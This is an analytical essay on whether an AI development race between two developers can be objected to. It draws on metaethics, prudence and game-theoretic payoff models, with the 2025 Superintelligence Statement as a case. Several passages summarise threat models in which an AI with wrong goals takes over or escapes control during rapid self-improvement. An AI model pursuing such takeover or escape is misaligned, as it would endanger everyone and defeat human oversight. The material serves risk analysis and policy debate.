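Constructivists think that moral truths depend on the values people would hold after reflection. On a version that the philosopher Sharon Street describes, the sentence means, for A's head, "You would judge this race wrong if you tested all your values against one another and against the facts." People can therefore make moral mistakes. In Street's example, a man thinks he has reason to treat members of some "out-group" worse than others, and he is mistaken if he would give up that judgement after reflecting. A's head may be making the same mistake if he ignores the deaths of foreigners. But the critic can no longer be sure that her objection applies to every racer, because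 a ruthless person's values might be perfectly coherent.

A relativist such as Gilbert Harman holds that people's moral duties depend on their commitments. On this view, the critic can say only that the race is wrong for anyone who has certain commitments, which she must list. Her claim can be true of a company whose founders have promised to put safety first, but it doesn't apply to a developer who has none of the listed commitments. She may oppose that developer, but she cannot truthfully say that he is violating a duty.

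J. L. Mackie's error theory is the most damaging view for the critic. Mackie agreed with realists about what the sentence means but thought it was false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008), error theorists think moral claims presuppose reasons that people have regardless of what they want, and that no such reasons exist. Enoch compares this to what most of us think about witches, which is that people once made sincere claims about them and were always mistaken. If error theory is right, the critic would have to give up her moral objection and say only that racing will frustrate people's aims.

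Error theory undermines the racer's case as much as the critic's. If all moral claims are false, so are "A democracy deserves to win" and "I have a right to compete." Most defences of racing that politicians and executives offer are moral claims of this kind. A racer who relies on error theory can still say that he wants to win, but he can no longer say that this desire justifies anything.

### Whether the critic may stand firm

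Enoch thinks metaethics makes a practical difference when people have to act together. Suppose two friends want to spend the afternoon together, but one would rather see a film and the other play tennis. They should toss a coin or take turns. Under Enoch's principle of Impartiality, when a conflict is due to mere preferences, the parties should step back from them and look for an even-handed solution. He writes that "standing one's ground is, in such cases, morally wrong."

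Now suppose they have to choose between two plans, one of which would cause dogs serious pain, and only one person thinks that causing this pain is wrong. She doesn't have to agree to toss a coin. She may stand firm, just as someone who knows the way to a house may refuse to compromise with someone who has it wrong. Enoch concludes that moral disagreements resemble factual ones. He argues that if moral judgements were only preferences, Impartiality would require a compromise about the dogs. Since it doesn't, theories that base morality on our attitudes must be mistaken. Applied to the AI race, his argument would mean that a critic who gives up realism has to compromise with the racer.

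He admits that Impartiality has many exceptions and that he cannot say exactly where it holds. He sets aside cases where standing firm would have very bad consequences. He also requires that the person who stands firm be correct and have better grounds than her opponent.

Manne and Sobel, in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, doubt that preferences and moral judgements differ in this way. If you have two watches and I have none, my wanting both doesn't mean you owe me one. If you want Brussels sprouts and I want you to eat dog food, you needn't mix any dog food into your sprouts. Manne and Sobel suggest that the friends in Enoch's example should compromise because both care more about spending the afternoon together than about what they do.

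They propose that people may generally stand firm in any kind of disagreement when it is particularly important that they get their way. To test this, they compare moral conflicts with conflicts of preference that matter about equally. Two friends who volunteer together disagree about whether it is morally better to help an amateur film society or to teach tennis to troubled youths. Their disagreement is moral but minor, so they should toss a coin. In another case, a man wants to spend the afternoon torturing a dog because he agrees that it is wrong. He and his friend have no moral disagreement, but the friend should certainly stand firm.

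Manne and Sobel's most useful case for a critic of racing is about a married couple who share their evening meals. Jack wants to add shrimp to their vegetarian diet. Jill objects, in one version because she thinks eating shrimp is wrong and in another, just as strongly, because she finds it disgusting. Manne and Sobel think that in both versions she may refuse and Jack may not insist, because a veto over what we eat matters more than being able to eat anything we like. Someone whom A's work might kill could similarly argue that a veto over being put in mortal danger matters more than A's freedom to build what it likes.

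This helps the critic, because hardly anything could matter more than whether everyone dies. She doesn't have to refute Blackburn before refusing to settle an extra eight percentage points of risk by a coin toss. Enoch replied to his opponents in *In defense of Taking Morality Seriously* (2014), but she can stand firm whichever side is right, on Enoch's principle if moral realism is true and on his opponents' principle if it isn't.

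But her opponent may say that it is just as important for A to win, because otherwise a tyranny will. Manne and Sobel allow importance to be either personal or impersonal, and they admit that a crude subjectivist, who understands importance only as importance to somebody, may have trouble here. Sinclair's expressivist account leads to a similar deadlock. He argues that people may stand by a concern if they endorse it on reflection, care about it deeply and hope others will come to share it. In his example, two nations claim the same river island, which is central to both their national stories, and both may hold out. If the critic and the racer are like the two nations, neither has to give way.

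Realism wouldn't end this deadlock either, because a racer can also believe it is an objective fact that liberty is worth the risk. Enoch's permission applies only to the critic or the racer, whichever is right. They can find out which only by arguing about the danger, the benefits and what people may impose on one another, as expressivists would also have to do.

### Street's evolutionary challenge

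Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that realism is hard to reconcile with what biology suggests about the origin of our values. She lists judgements that people accept in very different cultures: that we have reason to do what helps us survive, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, that we should return kindness, and that we may shun or punish those who harm us. Creatures with the opposite tendencies would have run off cliffs and attacked their young, so they would have left few descendants. Street thinks selection shaped basic tendencies to feel that something is called for, and that these tendencies then influenced the judgements people put into words. Chimpanzees seem to share the basic tendencies. She admits that the details are speculative.

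A realist has to say how this process is related to the independent moral truths he believes in. If he says there is no relation, then trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We would land there only by luck, and most of our moral beliefs would probably be false. He may answer that people can correct their values by reflection. Street replies that reflection tests some values against others, and all of them came from the same source.

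Suppose he says instead that our ancestors evolved to recognise moral truths because doing so helped them survive. This is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks a simpler one is better. Parents who valued their children fed and protected them, and so had more descendants, whether or not it was independently true that children are valuable. She concludes that value depends on the attitudes of creatures who value things. She thinks any good causal explanation of our values that leaves out moral truths would raise the same problem, not just Darwin's.

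Realists have several replies. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) defends the hypothesis that moral attitudes track moral facts. According to *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, Katia Vavova argues that evolutionary debunking works only if it leads to scepticism about everything. Enoch looks for a third factor that explains both the moral facts and our beliefs about them, and proposes that survival is at least somewhat good. If it is, then selection pushed creatures towards some true beliefs about value by favouring those that valued what helped them survive. Street can object that Enoch is assuming a judgement that selection would have given him. That would be a serious fault in an argument meant to convert a sceptic. It is less serious if Enoch is only explaining how his moral beliefs could be reliable, since nobody can assess all their own beliefs at once without assuming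 some of them. Street has shown that realists need to explain how moral beliefs could be reliable, but she hasn't refuted realism.

The values that people cite in favour of racing are at least as easy to explain by natural selection as the critic's values are, so a racer who uses such explanations to cast doubt on the critic's values casts at least as much doubt on his own case. Putting one's own people first looks like favouring kin on a larger scale, and striking at rivals before they strike looks like the impulse to shun or punish those who do harm. The critic's view that a stranger's life on another continent counts as much as a neighbour's is harder to explain in this way.

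The critic shouldn't make too much of this. If Street is right about reflection, people reached their impartial ideals by reasoning from the same inherited values, so the critic can't exempt hers from the challenge. She also relies on the value of survival, which comes first on Street's list. The challenge therefore threatens both sides' values about equally if they are realists. If they accept Street's constructivism, both sides keep their values and have to ask which ones they would still hold after reflection. A racer who says only that he wants to win has made no moral claim that Street could undermine, but he also hasn't justified anything.

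### Wrong, but with no reason to stop

The head of A might agree that the race is wrong but ask what that has to do with him. In *Internal and external reasons* (1979), Bernard Williams distinguished two interpretations of the claim that someone has a reason to do something. On the internal interpretation, the claim is true only if doing it would serve some motive the person has. These motives need not be selfish, and Williams included loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and habits of evaluation as well as desires. On the external interpretation, the claim can be true even if doing it would serve none of the person's motives.

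A person's internal reasons can differ from what they feel like doing. Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes the petrol in front of him is gin. The man thinks he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, but he is wrong. People can also have reasons they don't know about, and they can gain or lose motives by imagining more vividly what an outcome would be like.

Williams illustrated the idea of an external reason with Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story. Owen's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. Williams argued that a reason must be something a person could act on, and that Owen could act on the family tradition only if he came to care about it. His family would have to claim that he would come to care if he reasoned correctly. But reasoning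 has to start from motives he already has. If it could lead him from those motives to joining the army, he had an internal reason all along. Otherwise, it is hard to see how reason alone could produce the new motive. Williams thought it very plausible that all claims about external reasons are false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the resulting difficulty as a conflict between three claims, each of which many people find attractive:

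1. Some acts are wrong for anyone, whatever that person wants.
2. If an act is wrong for somebody, that person has a reason not to do it.
3. A person has a reason to do something only if it would serve some desire of theirs.

Suppose the head of A knows that mutual racing carries a 10% chance of killing everyone, cares only about being first, and would feel the same after any amount of reflection. Three claims then cannot all be true: the race is wrong for everyone, including him; if it is wrong for him, he has a reason to stop; and he has a reason to stop only if stopping would serve one of his desires. Relativists and error theorists reject the first. In 1972 Philippa Foot suggested rejecting the second, which would mean that he acts wrongly but has no reason to stop. Others reject the third. Michael Smith argues that if people were fully informed and resolved the conflicts among their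 desires, they would all want the same things, so A's head has the same reasons as everyone else. Richard Joyce replies that where people end up depends on the desires they start with. Joyce's reply seems more plausible for someone this single-minded.

The critic should therefore separate the claim that the race is wrong from the claim that a particular racer has a reason to stop. She can support the claim about the race with evidence about the danger and who is exposed to it. If Williams is right, she can support the claim about the racer only with evidence about what he cares about, or would care about if he thought clearly. He might then have no reason to stop, even if the race is as wrong as she says.

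If it does fail, she has to stop calling him irrational and can't expect argument alone to move him. She can still call him reckless and ask the government to restrain him. The public needs its own reasons to do that, but he doesn't have to share them, just as we hold a burglar even if nothing he cared about counted against burglary.

Few actual racers are likely to be so single-minded. Williams warned that we seldom know that a person would remain indifferent after proper deliberation. Most executives want their children to live, so, like the man with the petrol, an executive who races because he wrongly believes there is no danger has a reason to stop and doesn't know it. It may also matter which consequences the critic mentions. Harrison and Craig (1998), in *Internal and external reasons*, note that on Williams's view a person has a reason to give the distant future as much weight as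 the near future only if he happens to care about it in that way. A racer who doesn't care about people living a thousand years from now may still have a strong reason to stop for the sake of people he knows.

### Choosing what to defend

The critic can defend a metaethical view, argue only from the racer's own values, or rely on agreement among people who reject the race for different reasons.

Defending a view about whether moral facts are objective makes sense when the racer's only defence is that morality is a matter of taste. Even then, it may be quicker to ask whether he would say the same if a competitor copied his models through fraudulent accounts. If he would call that unfair, he doesn't really treat morality as taste. When the racer has other defences, a critic who argues for moral realism risks making a strong objection depend on a weaker claim, because many people who are unsure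 about realism have no doubt that it is wrong to gamble with everyone's lives.

Arguing from the racer's own values avoids Williams's problem, but the argument works only for as long as the racer holds those values.

The remaining option is what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on what to do and leave their deeper disagreements unresolved. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, apply the idea to AI policy, where some scholars worry mainly about present harms such as biased algorithms and others about more advanced systems. They recommend such agreements when a disagreement looks hard to resolve and a shared practical problem is urgent. They say such agreements made the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible, and they compare the idea to John Rawls's overlapping consensus, in which people with different moral or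 religious doctrines accept the same principles of justice. Disputes about metaethics are clearly hard to resolve, but, as Stix and Maas acknowledge, people disagree about whether AI is urgent enough.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is a good example. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". The signatories at its launch in October 2025 included Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* described them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. By late July 2026 the institute had counted 71,390 signatures.

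The signatories didn't all sign for the same reasons. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the actor Stephen Fry, who fears a power that nobody could understand or control. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, speaks of dignity and justice. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls the creation of superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous. Moore may think that God's law makes it wrong, and another signatory may be an expressivist, but they can sign the same statement without discussing what makes it wrong. If the racer asks whose preference this is, the critic can answer that people who disagree about much else have reached the same conclusion. Their agreement doesn't prove them right, but it makes her objection hard to dismiss as the product of one eccentric philosophy.

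Such an agreement can break down because its terms are vague. Stix and Maas warn against settling on principles so broad that nobody knows what they require. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said at the launch that experts want to "ban" superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell, another signatory, said the proposal was "not a ban" in the usual sense. The statement also doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus or how to measure public buy-in. The institute's own poll found that 64% of Americans think superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that 5% support the current unregulated development. Tegmark said 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence", but people who want some regulation may still want their country to get there first.

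Such an agreement can also break down when circumstances change. Stix and Maas call these agreements brittle, because people who have never compared their reasons don't know which future question will divide them. Suppose that A and B hold back for five years, and scientists then report that the remaining chance of catastrophe is 2%. One signatory may think that the benefits now justify going ahead. Another may say that no company should take a 2% chance of killing everyone. Prince Harry, who said that AI should "serve humanity, not replace it", might object even to a perfectly controllable system if it left people with nothing to do. Someone who thinks it immoral to build such a machine at all would object however low the risk was.

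Stix and Maas add that an early agreement can cut short a discussion that would have led everyone to a better policy, so they treat such an agreement as a stopgap and want it tied to concrete measures. A critic who relies on the statement should therefore ask her allies, while they are still allies, what they would accept as safe enough and who should decide.

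## Objecting on grounds of the racers' own interest

A racer who shares none of the critic's values still has aims of his own, and racing may defeat them. If the critic can show that he can expect to get more of what he wants by holding back, she gives him a reason that meets even Williams's conditions, because it serves motives he already has. She can do this without settling whether moral claims are true or persuading the head of A to care about strangers.

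### Prudence and the security dilemma

Political realists made objections of this kind long before anyone built an AI system. Morgenthau's *A Realist Theory of International Politics* calls prudence, the weighing of the consequences of the alternatives, "the supreme virtue in politics". He argues that an individual may decide to let the world perish for the sake of justice, but a government has no right to decide this for the people in its care. As a warning, he cites how France and Britain responded to the Soviet attack on Finland in 1939. They asked whether the attack was illegal, which it plainly was, but not what a war over it would do to them. Only Sweden's refusal to let their troops through saved them from fighting both the Soviet Union and Germany.

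A government repeats this mistake if it enters an AI race because its cause is just, without asking what the race will do to its own country. Morgenthau also considered prudence a moral duty, but a racer can apply his test without sharing that view.

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz described the security dilemma, a spiral in which each state's precautions frighten the others into taking more of their own. This can happen even when every state wants only safety, so a prudent state has to consider how its rival will react to its policy. (Mearsheimer, by contrast, thinks a prudent state takes as much power as it can.) If B will respond to A's racing by racing too, A should compare a world in which both race with one in which neither does.

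### What A and B can expect

The running example specifies the risks but not what the developers stand to gain. Suppose that, if humanity survives, the developer that finishes first gets 100 points of whatever it values, and the other gets 40 because some of the benefits spread. If there is a catastrophe, both get 0. A developer that races alone has a 90% chance of finishing first. If both race or neither does, each has a 50% chance.

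Each developer's expected payoff is the chance that humanity survives, multiplied by the average prize if it does.

- If both hold back, the average prize is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70. Humanity survives 98% of the time, so each can expect 0.98 × 70 = 68.6.
- If both race, the average prize is still 70, but the chance of survival falls to 90%, so each can expect 0.90 × 70 = 63.0.
- If one races alone, its average prize is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94, and its rival's is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 40 = 46. Humanity survives 92% of the time, so the racer can expect 86.5 and the rival 42.3.

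| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 68.6, B 68.6 | A 42.3, B 86.5 |
| **A races** | A 86.5, B 42.3 | A 63.0, B 63.0 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (86.5 against 68.6) or races (63.0 against 42.3). The same is true for B, so both race and get 63.0, although each would have got 68.6 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation. The mathematician Albert Tucker named it after a story about two suspects who are each tempted to betray the other.

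The critic can truthfully tell A that it loses 5.6 points because of the race. But A would lose another 20.7 by stopping alone, so her argument gives it a reason to seek an agreement with B, but not to hold back without one. A government could also change the payoffs. If it reliably fined any developer 21 points for racing, each would do better to hold back whatever the other did.

### When racing alone stops paying

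Now suppose racing is more dangerous, with a 30% chance of catastrophe if one developer races and 35% if both do. A lone racer can expect 0.70 × 94 = 65.8, and its rival 32.2. If both race, each can expect 45.5. If both hold back, each can still expect 68.6, so A does better to hold back if B does. If B races, A still does better to race, because 45.5 is more than 32.2.

This is a trust dilemma. Each developer prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will not. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither developer can gain by changing course alone.

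With the other numbers fixed, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma when r, the risk from lone racing, rises above about 27%, because 94 × (1 − r) then falls below 68.6. The risk from mutual racing affects whether A should race when B does. If that risk exceeded 54% while the risk from lone racing stayed at 30%, A would do better to hold back even if B raced.

The switching point also depends on how bad A considers losing. If A thought that coming second was as bad as a catastrophe, so that the loser's 40 points became 0, racing alone would be in A's interest until its risk passed about 46%. Much of the literature on racing and self-interest is an argument about how large these quantities are.

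### War, lost control and power at home

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts for the sake of argument what advocates of racing believe: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and put their own survival first. The paper argues that these same beliefs imply that a race is extremely dangerous for the racer.

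The first danger for a state racing to build superintelligence is war. Nuclear powers are fairly safe from one another because each can answer an attack with a devastating one of its own. If the racer's project threatened to take that ability away, a rival might attack its data centres or chip factories before the project was complete, perhaps with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, and hope to keep the war limited. Rivals might not attack if they hadn't noticed what superintelligence would mean, but then the racer would have little reason to hurry. The racer could try to hide the project, but that is hard when the work needs enormous data centres. Or rivals might not attack because they expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time to spare for safety.

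A racer that avoided war could still lose control of the AI system it built. To beat every army and every other AI system, the system would probably have to improve very fast, and methods for controlling its predecessors might stop working before anyone could invent new ones. If the racer did keep control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. That would make a coup much easier, so the United States might lose its democracy even if it won the race.

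The argument about war changes A's calculation the most, because a rival has the most reason to attack a developer that is pulling ahead. If A also faced a 21% chance of a war that left it with nothing when it raced alone, its expected payoff from doing so would fall from 86.5 to 68.3, even at the original 8% risk of catastrophe. That is just below what mutual restraint offers. The argument about democracy should worry citizens and legislators, but someone who expects to be among the few in charge may find the prospect attractive.

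A state is in a trust dilemma only if it prefers mutual restraint to winning, not just to a race. Katzke and Futerman conclude that any non-negligible chance of a project causing one of these disasters is enough to put states in one, but A still prefers to race alone at an 8% chance of killing everyone. They come close to this problem in an example where the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control, but that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build it and either lose control or dominate everyone else. A state that considers domination as bad as extinction will build it. The physicist Arthur Compton thought extinction was worse. Of the first atomic test, which some feared might set fire to the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. A critic who argues from the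 racer's self-interest can appeal to Compton's ranking only if the racer shares it.

### More risks and a smaller prize

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also argue that racing is in no state's interest. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can act on its own and is at least as good as the most capable people at every kind of mental work. They identify five ways it could cause a catastrophe, meaning at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. A system with the wrong goals might take over, or somebody might use an obedient one to dominate the world. A frightened rival might start a preventive war. Rapid disruptions might accumulate until institutions collapsed, or people might hand over one task after another to well-behaved systems until they no longer governed anything.

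These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to deal with the others. Small risks also add up quickly. Five independent risks of 7% each give a combined risk of about 30%, which is past A's switching point of 27%. But some of the five would exist without a race, and a state could survive some of them. They are also not fully independent, because someone who doubts that AGI is near will discount all five. The list therefore makes a high total plausible but does not establish it.

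Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that a state that drops its safety rules for speed gives up lasting protection for a lead of a few months. As evidence, he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

If leads are that short, the winner's prize is smaller, but a smaller prize by itself changes A's decision only if it shrinks a lot. At the original risks, A stops gaining from racing alone only when the winner's 100 points fall to about 47, which is 7 more than the loser's 40. A smaller prize matters more when the risk is also higher. If coming first were worth 70 points, A would stop gaining from racing alone at a risk of about 20%, instead of 27%. The critic's case is therefore strongest when it argues both that the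 danger is greater and that the prize is smaller.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race. Both versions of the example fit this, since A's best reply to a racing B is to race. But they argue that such certainty is implausible and that a state can influence its opponent's behavior. If B copied whatever A did, A would be choosing between 68.6 and 63.0, and would hold back even at the original risks.

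### A formal condition for racing

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, turn the disagreement into a short inequality. Two identical countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to develop AGI. Let W be the payoff for coming first, L the payoff for coming second, and x the chance that a country comes first if it holds back while the other races. If either country races, both pay a cost c for the added danger. Racing against a rival that holds back pays when

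(0.5 − x) × (W − L) > c

The first bracket is how much racing improves a country's chance of coming first, and the second is how much coming first is worth. If their product is greater than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is greater, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which here has the structure of a trust dilemma. With the figures for A and B, the product is 0.4 × 60 = 24. The running example treats danger a little differently, since a catastrophe wipes out the payoffs instead of subtracting a fixed amount, but the comparison is the same. Racing alone raises A's average prize by 24 points, from 70 to 94, so it leaves A worse off only if the added danger takes away more than 24 points.

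In this model, one racer is enough to cause all the harm, so a country never benefits from holding back against a rival that races, however large c is. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among their simplifications. They also assume that both countries have the same information, see the same risks and gain nothing from letting the other go first and learning from it.

They then let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. If p is the chance that it does not arrive in a given round, and each country sticks to one policy, mutual restraint is stable when

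((1 − p) / p) × [(0.5 − x) × (W − L) − c] < h − g

Here h is what a country earns in each round before AGI if both hold back, and g is what it would earn by racing alone. Suppose c is 6, which makes the term in square brackets 18. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a country has to earn 2 points more per round from restraint than from racing. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 18 more. Agreements are therefore easier to keep while AGI looks distant, which gives countries a self-interested reason to negotiate early.

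This condition may be hard to meet even early on, because companies that release better models sooner often earn more from them. In that case h − g is negative, and restraint is unstable unless c is above 24. Countries do better if they can punish each other. If each threatens to race permanently once the other races, and AGI is far enough away, restraint can last provided that both earn more by holding back together than by racing together.

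### When a moratorium would serve a state

A racer may underestimate how bad a catastrophe would be, as well as how likely it is. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume a 15% risk of losing control if a developer races and wins, based on surveys of AI researchers. They ask how bad losing control must be before a moratorium on superintelligence is in a state's interest. They value winning safely at 1 and a catastrophe at −C. Losing safely is worth 0 if the winner takes everything.

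Roussel and colleagues' formulas give two thresholds for C when two equally capable states are fairly sure how superintelligence can be built. Below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a trust dilemma, which the researchers call the world of Trust. Above 8.9, each does better by pausing, whatever the other does. For A and B, C is about 0.67, because a catastrophe is 40 points worse than losing and winning is 60 points better than losing. They would still race at a risk of 15%.

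A large lead makes the leading state more willing to pause, because it will probably win anyway. It makes the trailing state less willing, because a reckless sprint is its best chance of catching up. A state that is far behind will match a pause only if C reaches about 4.2. The leader may then pause while the other state races, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. If American officials seek a bigger lead before any slowdown, that lead could make China less willing to slow down with them.

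The model treats a pause as completely safe, which favours a moratorium, whereas A and B still face a 2% risk when both hold back. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which is campaigning for a ban.

Roussel and colleagues stress that states act on the danger they perceive, and argue that this perception is rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the declaration 28 countries signed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and the government safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, and it reflects the views of researchers and the public more than those of the people who decide, such as President Trump, who has dismissed the companies' warnings.

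### Kreps's case for speed

If delay is itself dangerous, a prudent state should hurry. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes opposing views on whether it is. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that a fast and fairly open advance to AGI could make war less likely, because states blunder into crises mainly when they do not know what their rivals can do or intend. The United States and the Soviet Union had this problem between 1945 and 1962, during repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is harder to observe than missiles, because progress is hidden in code, data and private computing clusters. The longer this uncertainty lasts, the more chances states have to misjudge one another.

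Kreps adds that once AGI arrived, governments might use it to forecast how a rival would react to a blockade or how imposing sanctions would hurt their own economies. Rivals whose forecasts roughly agreed would be less likely to misread each other.

Her argument could reverse the calculation for A and B. If holding back for five more years carried more than about an 8% chance of ruinous war, and racing carried none, each would do better if both raced.

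But Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so moving faster could shorten a long period of uncertainty. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, predicts in the same volume that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, hurrying would shorten that period only slightly and leave less time for safety work. He also gives evidence that competition makes companies less careful. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if others did. Outside testers sometimes got only days with a new model before its release, although companies had once held models back for months.

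Kreps also assumes that developers will disclose a good deal, such as their test results and how much computing power they use. She admits that this creates another prisoner's dilemma, because a state that discloses its progress while its rival hides may fall behind. And according to Roussel and colleagues, a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed that knowing too much about a rival's progress can make disaster more likely, because developers then skimp on safety. Kreps still has a good argument against secrecy, but it is not yet an argument for speed, because A and B could publish their test results while holding back on development.

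### What verification can do

An agreement to hold back helps A only if A can tell whether B is keeping to it. In a prisoner's dilemma, verification also has to remove the temptation to cheat. Suppose B promises to hold back as long as A does, and to race as soon as it catches A racing. The threat is believable, since B gets 63.0 if both race and 42.3 if it holds back alone. If B would catch A in time with probability d, A can expect 63.0 × d + 86.5 × (1 − d) from cheating. That is less than the 68.6 A gets if both hold back when d is above about 76%. Inspectors who caught three cheats in four would fall just short, and they would not deter anyone if they caught a cheat only after it had secured its lead.

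In a trust dilemma, neither side wants to cheat, so verification only has to reassure each side that the other is holding back. Katzke and Futerman infer that verification can be far from perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better than mutual racing. But how good it must be depends on what a state gains by matching the other's restraint and what it loses by holding back while the other races. With risks of 30% and 35%, A gains 2.8 points in the first case and loses 13.3 in the second, so it has to be about 83% sure that B will hold back. With risks of 60% and 65%, A would have to be only about 16% sure. Imperfect inspections are therefore good enough for states that think racing is close to suicide, but states that think it merely very dangerous will need much better ones.

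People disagree about whether inspectors could reach these levels. Katzke and Futerman point out that a superintelligence project would need huge data centres, which other states can observe from outside, and that auditors, whistleblowers and devices on the chips could help. They draw on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control is easiest when a technology's military uses are easy to tell apart from its civilian ones and the technology is not used throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman think AI in general does not meet these conditions but superintelligence projects would. They concede that checking would be harder if developers learned to train across many sites or with much less computing power.

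In a chapter of the same volume as Kreps's, Vaynman and Volpe say AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control, because inspectors could hardly check it without learning military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards that would make military systems recognisable. This would make AI easier to monitor but would not by itself slow its development.

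### Where self-interest gives the critic nothing to say

The payoffs for A and B leave out the five years they would have to wait if both held back, which will matter to an impatient developer. At the original risks, if A and B discount future gains by more than about 1.7% a year, they prefer racing together to holding back together, and the critic can no longer argue that the race defeats their own aims. In the riskier version, mutual restraint beats racing alone by only 2.8 points, and a discount of less than 1% a year is enough to turn the trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma.

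A racer who believes the danger is small has no self-interested reason to stop. If the head of A thinks that racing alone carries a 1% risk, he expects about 93 points from it, and evidence about the danger will do more to change his mind than game theory. Even if he accepts the critic's figures of 30% and 35%, he may believe that the head of B does not. He will then expect B to race, and will race too. Each racer therefore has to be convinced of the danger and also know that the other is convinced.

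A country's interests can also differ from those of the people who run it. Roussel and colleagues note that American governments face an election every four years and may sacrifice a long-term national interest to win one. A company executive may likewise expect to be rewarded for a successful release well before any catastrophe.

The calculation does not include outsiders. Suppose that racing while B holds back carries a 25% risk of killing all 8 billion people. A can expect 70.5 points from racing, against 68.6 from mutual restraint, so on grounds of self-interest it should race. The answer would be the same if the catastrophe killed only the people at A and B.

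## Objecting on grounds of expected consequences

A consequentialist critic also considers the effects on people whose welfare isn't included in the developers' payoffs, so her objection can stand whether or not racing serves A's interests.

To support this objection, the objector first specifies the alternative to racing, since racing could be worse than a five-year delay and still better than never building the technology. She then estimates how much risk racing adds and how much harm delay would do, including the deaths of people the technology might have saved. She decides whose lives count, and above all whether to include people not yet born, and then compares the totals.

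### Why competition adds risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gave critics a formal argument that competition itself makes a disaster more likely. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's level of safety.

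Teams value their own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 they do not mind who wins, and at e = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anybody is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Taking the win from a rival is worth s × e to it, because who wins matters only if the AI works, and only as much as the team minds losing. Against this, the team wins one time in n, where n is the number of teams, and its AI is then more dangerous by ε. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the loss balance, which happens when

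s = μ / (e × n)

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build AI first. When no team knows its own capability or its rivals', each chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), capped at 1, which means taking every precaution. Here n is the number of teams, μ is how much capability matters relative to safety in winning the race, and e is the enmity between teams. If μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

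Knowledge makes things worse. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two teams when μ is 1:

| | Full enmity (e = 1) | Half enmity (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Each team knows only its own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone knows everyone's | 67% | 42% |

When capabilities are public, the closer a leader's nearest rival is, the less careful the leader can be without being overtaken. At full enmity, a leader ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of only 0.1.

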